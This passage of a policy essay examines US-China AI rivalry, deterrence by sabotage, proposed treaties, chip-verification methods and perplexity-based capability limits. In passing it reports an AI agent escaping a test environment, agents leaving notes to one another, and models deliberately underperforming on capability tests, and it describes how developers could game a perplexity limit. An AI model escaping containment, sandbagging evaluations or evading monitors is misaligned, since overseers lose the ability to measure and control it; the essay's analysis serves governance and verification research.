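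Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that threats of equal damage would deter such an attack. A country losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy the leader's better ones. Threats of heavier retaliation are more frightening but harder to believe. Mueller also notes that placing likely targets near civilians can discourage an attack by making escalation more likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead want data centers in remote places, which would save lives in a strike but make one more tempting.

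A state that expects an attack also has reason to hurry. Mazarr and his colleagues argued that whoever reached superintelligence first could block the other side's attack, and they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government might also strike early because it expected the other to. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this a danger of the race itself and say that clear warnings and inspections would reduce it. They are right that the fear would exist without their strategy, but a public promise to attack at a certain point gives the other side one more reason to pass that point quickly and in secret.

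Formal models give conflicting results. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that in a single round between the United States and China, both would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse, while shared dangers such as misalignment could make cooperation possible. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Both results are plausible, because small changes in the assumed risks also turned the earlier two-country game from a race into mutual restraint.

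### Would AGI upset the nuclear balance?

MAIM rests on the assumption that superintelligence could let its owner dominate even a nuclear power. James Fearon doubts this in Kreps and colleagues' collection, pointing out that nuclear weapons already help protect weak states. North Korea has 7 percent of the American population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon writes that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between major powers was like a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won. Between nuclear powers it is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome.

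To escape this, an attacker would need to destroy nearly every enemy weapon at once. Suppose the enemy has 200 and each has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. The calculation is similar for data centers, but a single surviving data center can only continue the project slowly, while a single surviving missile can destroy a city. No one could rehearse such an attack at full scale, so even a very capable AI would struggle to estimate its chance of success. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop bombs delivered by smugglers or underwater drones.

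Hendrycks and Khoja believe a sole owner of superintelligence might still undermine nuclear deterrence, through much better missile defenses, cyberweapons or something nobody has thought of. Fearon accepts that an AI able to control minds would change everything, but argues that no policy can guard against AI if people may imagine it having any ability at all. Fearon has the stronger argument for the first years after AGI, when factories and armed forces would still need time to turn ideas into weapons, but nobody can be confident about a longer period.

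Fearon's argument covers only one of the two motives for sabotage, because he takes no position on AI that acts against its owners. A government that feared a rival's misaligned AI would still want to stop that AI, and the government's own nuclear weapons would not protect against it.

Mueller adds that a false belief that a rival was about to neutralize their weapons could be enough to make leaders attack, much as desperation led Japan into a disastrous war in 1941. The wider nuclear situation makes such fears more plausible. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and Washington is building a large missile defense system called Golden Dome. But Mueller also notes that China may be content to follow closely, steal what it can and put AI to use faster than the Americans, in which case an attack would hurt its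 own plans.

### What players do in wargames

*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game in which teams, typically four, play technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the game's developers found that governments sometimes use military force when they think they are falling behind, to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. In these games, disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI but did not stop it.

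MIRI's author saw a similar pattern in such tabletop exercises, including those based on *AI 2027*. The American and Chinese players often secretly sabotaged each other, and both projects continued, but more slowly. Even physical attacks did not halt AI development in the sessions the author had seen.

These results support the claim that worried governments would attack, and count against the claim that attacks would succeed. They are weak evidence on both points, because players know the game is about dangerous AI and whoever runs it largely decides how much damage sabotage does. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's Day After AGI exercises, which examine decisions more closely. Participants play senior American officials who discuss a crisis and recommend a response to the president. Because all the roles are American, the exercises cannot test whether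 Beijing would give in to a threat.

### Do the two governments think this way?

The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, has urged policymakers to put the strategy into action. There is little public evidence of what officials think. Mazarr, writing around the start of 2026, thought neither side seemed to see the contest in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there, and most reports suggested that Chinese experts expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. This assessment predates the summer's security incidents and the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs, so it may no longer hold.

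If Mazarr was right, MAIM did not yet describe the actual situation, even if each country could sabotage the other's data centers, because a threat deters only those who know about it and take it seriously. Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that nobody had yet made a clear bid for dominance, but their claim would then be a prediction.

Mazarr proposes that the two governments formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and defends its own. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want an AI industry that can survive an attack and ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons. This approach, the reverse of keeping projects exposed, suits a world in which AI improves gradually and no lead is decisive. If Chinese leaders came to believe an American lead would be decisive, they might see the months before the defenses were ready as their last chance to strike.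 Mazarr admits that promises alone would not remove such fears, because the two countries trust each other too little.

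## Could the two governments agree on limits and check each other?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. As of early December 2026, they had not announced any limit on AI development or any right to inspect each other's projects. An agreement that slowed the race would need both, because neither country has reason to hold back unless it believes the other is doing the same.

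### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no joint commitments. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government gave up much by saying this, since neither had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine, and the pledge included no way to verify compliance.

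Contact became more frequent in 2026. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) expected a fourth meeting in Miami in December. AI came up in the trade negotiations before the Washington summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

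The Washington summit created a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents that some compared to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports no major breakthroughs.

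A government can only pass on warnings it has received, and no federal safety rule required OpenAI to tell the US government about the notes its agents left one another in May.

Xi offered to continue the dialogue and to work with the United States against the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Beijing then called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Trump wanted to "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI (Jordan Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules and Xi again urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

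Xi's position is easier to take for a country that is behind, because common rules would slow the leading country more. China has also refused to cooperate when it saw a disadvantage. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a blueprint for military AI at a summit in Seoul, and that July it had suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement could break down over a similar dispute.

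The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed on November 10 that the two countries share methods for testing advanced models. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would leave smaller operations to AI. Under either wording, an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered a strike or approved it without review.

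BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement, but Bessent's account mentions no limits on what either country may build. Washington also did not offer to relax its chip controls. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened them further and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.

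### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, released a far more ambitious plan called *AI 2040*. It is also a scenario, but the group recommends this one and considers it "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, American and Chinese leaders act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would have arrived in 2030 without an agreement. The group calls this Plan A and considers it the "least bad plan" it knows.

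The two governments first take joint control of new AI chips, so that neither can secretly add to its computing power. They also search for existing chips and move them into data centers that both sides inspect. Finally, they agree on a shared limit on AI capabilities. The limit rises over time, which lets safety researchers study better models without either side racing ahead.

Plan A lets compute keep growing but deliberately slows the search for better algorithms. This makes progress easier to monitor, because inspectors can count chips but not ideas. A serious drawback is that if somebody discovers a much more efficient algorithm anyway, the world will have an enormous stock of chips to run it on. One participant in the discussion of AI Futures Project's plan would therefore restrict compute and let algorithms keep improving, and guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

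Another participant reads Plan A as assuming that the agreement will eventually collapse. In that case, it has to last long enough for alignment research to catch up with AI. Ten years is a long time for rivals to keep an agreement. With a 6 percent chance of breaking down each year, an agreement has about a 54 percent chance (0.94¹⁰) of lasting that long.

### What could a hidden 1.5 percent do?

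The search for existing chips will miss some. If the whole stock were equivalent to 20 million Nvidia H100 chips and the two governments found 98.5 percent of it, they would miss the equivalent of 300,000 H100s.

That is a lot of computing power. In training, an H100 can manage roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so in 100 days the hidden chips could perform

300,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁷ operations.

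This is about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A violator with all the missing chips could train a model on the scale of 2025's frontier models.

Hiding such a project would be difficult. With cooling and other equipment, each chip might need 1.4 kilowatts, so 300,000 chips would need 420 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. The cheat could divide the chips among 300 sites, each with 1,000 chips and needing only 1.4 megawatts. But the chips would then have to exchange data over much slower connections, which makes training a single large model harder. The missing chips would also probably be spread among many owners, including smugglers and ordinary companies that had lost track of them.

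A rough calculation, which isn't the forecasters' own, shows how the remaining chips could still leave about a decade. Suppose the agreement starts in 2028, two years before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and the leading developer has 20 percent of the world's compute. The hidden project starts with about a thirteenth of that. On Aschenbrenner's figures, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, so the leader would have improved ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. The hidden project has to make up both gaps, a factor of

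81 × 13.3 ≈ 1,080,

and joint control of new chips prevents it from adding hardware. It must get everything from better algorithms. If efficiency still tripled every year, this would take 6.4 years. If efficiency only doubled, because a small secret team could run few experiments, it would take ten.

This result may not hold if AI automates AI research. If the hidden project's AI made its algorithms improve five times faster, the 6.4 years would shrink to about 15 months. The agreement therefore needs to start before AI can do most AI research, or at least before it can do so with few chips. One participant in the discussion estimates that around 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on having a lot of compute. If that is right, a small project would be slow even if its AI were excellent at research. But the estimate is a guess, and much of Plan A depends on it.

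### A stricter treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at MIRI drafted in 2025, would halt frontier AI development rather than slow it. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and monitors runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training GPT-4 took 20 times that upper limit, and Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took four times the limit. Existing models could stay in use, but nobody could train new ones at that scale.

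The treaty would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it where inspectors can watch it. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could secretly do a small training run of 10²² operations in about 18 days, but would need about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴.

A limit on operations weakens as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples every year, after two years a developer can do with 10²⁴ operations what would have taken nine times as many at the start. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and other work that would make the treaty hard to enforce. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Members would withhold chips from countries that refused to join, and could respond to a dangerous project with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort,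 force.

Under the treaty, people would lose whatever medicines and scientific discoveries better models would have produced, and alignment researchers could not study the more capable systems that worry them. Governments would also have to police what scientists study and publish. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

| | Plan A | MIRI's draft treaty |
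|---|---|---|
| AI capability | Rises under a shared ceiling | Stays near or below present levels |
| Supply of compute | Keeps growing under joint control | Only in monitored clusters |
| Research on algorithms | Slowed, with ideas made public | Dangerous work banned |
| Greatest weakness | A cheap algorithm meets a huge stock of chips | Requires much more sacrifice and policing |

*AI 2040* also describes a stricter Plan S, which would try to gain more than 25 years. In the discussion, one of the forecasters concedes that it "might even be better than Plan A". The choice depends largely on how hard alignment is. If researchers can solve it in ten years with help from increasingly capable AI, Plan A gives them the time and the tools. If alignment takes several decades, Plan A's ceiling will rise too soon.

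### What inspectors could check

Some verification methods are available today, and others need years of engineering.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centers are | In use |
| Sales records and chip counts | How many chips a declared site has | Usable now, with access |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where a chip is | Early versions exist |
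| Repeating samples of a training run | Whether the developer did the work it declared | Needs development |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | What a chip may be used for | Needs years of development |
| Testing models | Whether a model is below the ceiling | Exists, but models may hide abilities |

Counting chips at a declared site is the easiest check, and arms inspectors have done comparable work. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors were stationed at a plant in Utah. They could watch what left the gate without learning everything that happened inside.

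The time a chip takes to reply to a message shows how far away it could be, because a signal in an optical cable covers only about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a message and receives the reply within two thousandths of a second, the signal has traveled at most 400 kilometers there and back, so the chip is at most 200 kilometers away. It could be in Malaysia, as its owner claims, but not in mainland China. In December 2025 Nvidia announced location software that customers can choose to install. A treaty would need a version that owners could not remove or cause to report a false location, for example by moving the secret key that identifies the chip.

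It's harder to establish what chips are doing. A developer could save copies of its model at regular points in training, along with a record of the data. Inspectors could then pick segments at random and repeat them to see whether they get the same result. If a developer falsified 1 percent of the segments, 300 random checks would catch it with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent.

To check a developer's declared work by repeating it, inspectors would have to handle model weights and training data, the secrets that spies want most. A jointly guarded computer that reports only "match" or "no match" could protect those secrets, but engineers from both countries would have to trust its hardware. Small differences between chips can also change the results of an honest run, so the inspectors would need to know how large a mismatch is suspicious. Repeating declared work also would not reveal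 work on chips that the developer hasn't declared.

Plan A's capability ceiling is the hardest part to verify. Developers struggle to measure their own models' capabilities, and a misaligned model might deliberately do badly in a test. A state that wanted to appear to comply could help the model underperform. Counts of chips and computing operations are therefore more reliable than capability tests, although they are a less direct measure of what worries people. An agreement could sensibly begin with a register of chips and exchanges of inspectors at a few data centers, since these require little new technology.

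### Would governments accept it?

In a comment on *AI 2040*, a reader objects that it assumes political leaders will come to think like AI safety researchers by 2028. The reader argues that most politicians see China and AI as separate problems, and that a government that did believe in superintelligence would take over the AI companies before it made a deal. But a government could do both. Owning the companies would make it easier to ensure that they complied with the deal, though it would also bring the dangers of a single national project.

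The first point is stronger. Trump opposes even modest regulation, and a formal treaty needs 67 Senate votes. A president can make an agreement without the Senate, but Chinese leaders know that a successor can leave it, as Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. But the two governments agreed on their first AI incident channel within a single summit, and a disaster could change what they are willing to consider. Working out the technical details beforehand would matter most then, because negotiators in a hurry tend to use whatever plan already exists.

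The two governments would also have to agree on how to divide new chips. Dividing them in proportion to what each country had in March 2025 would leave China at a permanent disadvantage of about five to one, while an equal split would mean the United States helps its rival catch up. Almost any formula in between is possible, but each side could easily see what it would lose with every percentage point it conceded, which makes this a harder bargain than a joint statement about human control.

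### Cheating with better algorithms

The longest argument about Plan A is over algorithmic discoveries. One critic thinks researchers will probably find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centers useless. The critic wants security clearances for researchers and heavy penalties for spreading discoveries, with Chinese officials enforcing these rules in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

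Kokotajlo's group answers that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The group wants algorithmic ideas to be public, because secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to judge the risks of AI and whether developers' safety arguments are sound. Restricting what scientists may tell each other also has the usual harms of censorship.

Another participant objects to the critic's version because, if only the two governments know the efficient algorithm, each can secretly run it on a few chips that the other will never find. The agreement would then last only if both feared misalignment too much to use the algorithm even in secret. The critic largely accepts this and hopes only for delay. Openness has a different weakness, since a published breakthrough would be available to everyone.

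Verification based on chips works only while dangerous AI needs many chips, and no one knows how long that will last. Governments could track how much compute it takes to reproduce a given level of ability. If that amount fell quickly, they would have to lower the limits on unregistered clusters or accept that the agreement was ending.

Cheating may also be harder to expose than advocates hope, even though a large secret project employs many people who might talk. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons program. Western governments learned its real scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A similar AI project would need chips and electricity as well as people, so it would leave more traces than a laboratory, but these would help only if inspectors could follow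 them.

### The American lead and the danger of surveillance

A shared ceiling would end the United States' lead in capability. If American companies stop at the ceiling and Chinese companies are four to eight months behind, Chinese companies would reach it four to eight months later, or sooner with stolen models. Many officials would see this as giving away the country's main advantage.

The United States would lose less from an agreement than it seems. American companies would still have more chips, so if the agreement collapsed, the two countries would start from the same capability but the United States would have much more compute. It would also be giving up a lead that it might lose anyway, and in return it could inspect Chinese data centers. That is a bad trade if American officials think their companies can control superintelligence and use it well, but a much better one if the companies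 can't control it, because a lead in building something uncontrollable has little value.

Monitoring could also help a government oppress people. Officials who know what every large data center is doing might find out which dissidents use a model and what they ask it. The stricter treaty would require states to watch certain researchers, and a list of those researchers would be useful to any security service. China's regulators already control what chatbots may say, and an international agreement could give them more tools and a respectable excuse for using them.

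Inspectors can avoid much of this by checking hardware and total operations without reading users' conversations. Home computers and small clusters can stay outside the system. The agreement could ban inspectors from passing personal data to the police, though citizens of an authoritarian country could not enforce the ban in court. Joint control of new chips creates a larger danger, since the two governments would decide who else may have advanced AI. Other countries would have good reason to demand a share in running the system, and the chip makers in Taiwan and the makers of chip-making machines in the Netherlands could give them some bargaining power.

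### Limits proposed by the companies

Many people who build frontier AI have asked for a slower pace. In July 2026, an open letter asked the US government to pace AI development. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) counts 1,134 signatories from AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Signing carries some professional risk for employees, but the letter binds neither their employers nor the government.

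On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people themselves became more capable. This resembles Plan A's rising ceiling, but, as Constantin notes, the proposal doesn't specify a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

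OpenAI reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. It said that pausing puts a company at a real competitive disadvantage and argued that only shared rules can keep careful companies from falling behind. The White House accord that OpenAI signed in September contains no such limit.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. That is enough time to run more tests, and at a progress multiplier of 10, the wait would delay nearly five months' worth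 of ordinary algorithmic work. But two weeks is much too short for an independent body to investigate a serious warning sign.

### What perplexity measures

A limit on capability needs a unit of measurement. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had recommended it eight days earlier.

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity is the typical number of equally likely choices that would leave someone as uncertain as the model is. Suppose that a model gives the correct token a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another. Its perplexity over the two is

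√(2 × 8) = 4,

as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so both rank models in the same order.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes a proposal under which companies would not pass the first limit until they could monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific standard. It reports that GPT-3.5's loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems when this loss fell to about 0.76.

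*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a huge body of text, so perplexity tracks the main source of progress. A perplexity limit would also catch progress that a limit on training operations misses, because a more efficient algorithm lowers perplexity without using more compute. A METR employee makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but is unsure whether perplexity is exactly the right measure.

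Small differences in the chosen number would matter a lot. At METR's estimated pace since February 2026, OpenAI's loss falls by 0.05 in about four months, compared with more than two years at the earlier pace.

### How a company could get around the limit

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, welcomed the idea of shared measures but warned against basing a limit on loss alone. The most important problem is that a model can become much more capable in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, without any change in its pretraining loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, gives these examples:

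| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, so it would reach a limit first, but o3 and o1 are more capable by Anthropic's index. A company that hit the limit could move its chips to reinforcement learning and continue. Kaplan thinks such a limit might make things worse, since it would push every developer towards what may be the more dangerous kind of training.

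Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a likely range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for closed models, a cap could at best roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because companies would put more effort into everything the cap didn't cover.

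A company could also manipulate the test. Under this limit, developers would want a model to look worse than it is, which is much easier than making it look better. They could leave out training data that resembles the test or present the test text in an unfamiliar format. The model would then predict the test text badly but still be excellent at other work. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare the companies' figures.

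An independent body could fix part of this by keeping a secret collection of text and testing every company's models on it. It would have to measure performance per character, because companies divide text into tokens differently. But a company could still submit an older model and keep a better one for internal use, so inspectors would also need access to its training records and data centers.

Kaplan would combine several measures: overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A combination is harder to game, since a company that improved its models by another route would probably change at least one of the measures, but it leaves more room for argument about whether a company has reached a limit. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in which measures others adopt, so neither should make the final decision. The Rupture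 Brief reports that Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which OpenAI's two essays do not mention.

Inspectors could apply a perplexity limit more easily to Chinese models than to closed American ones, as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their weights. Ivanov could measure open-weight models without anyone's permission.
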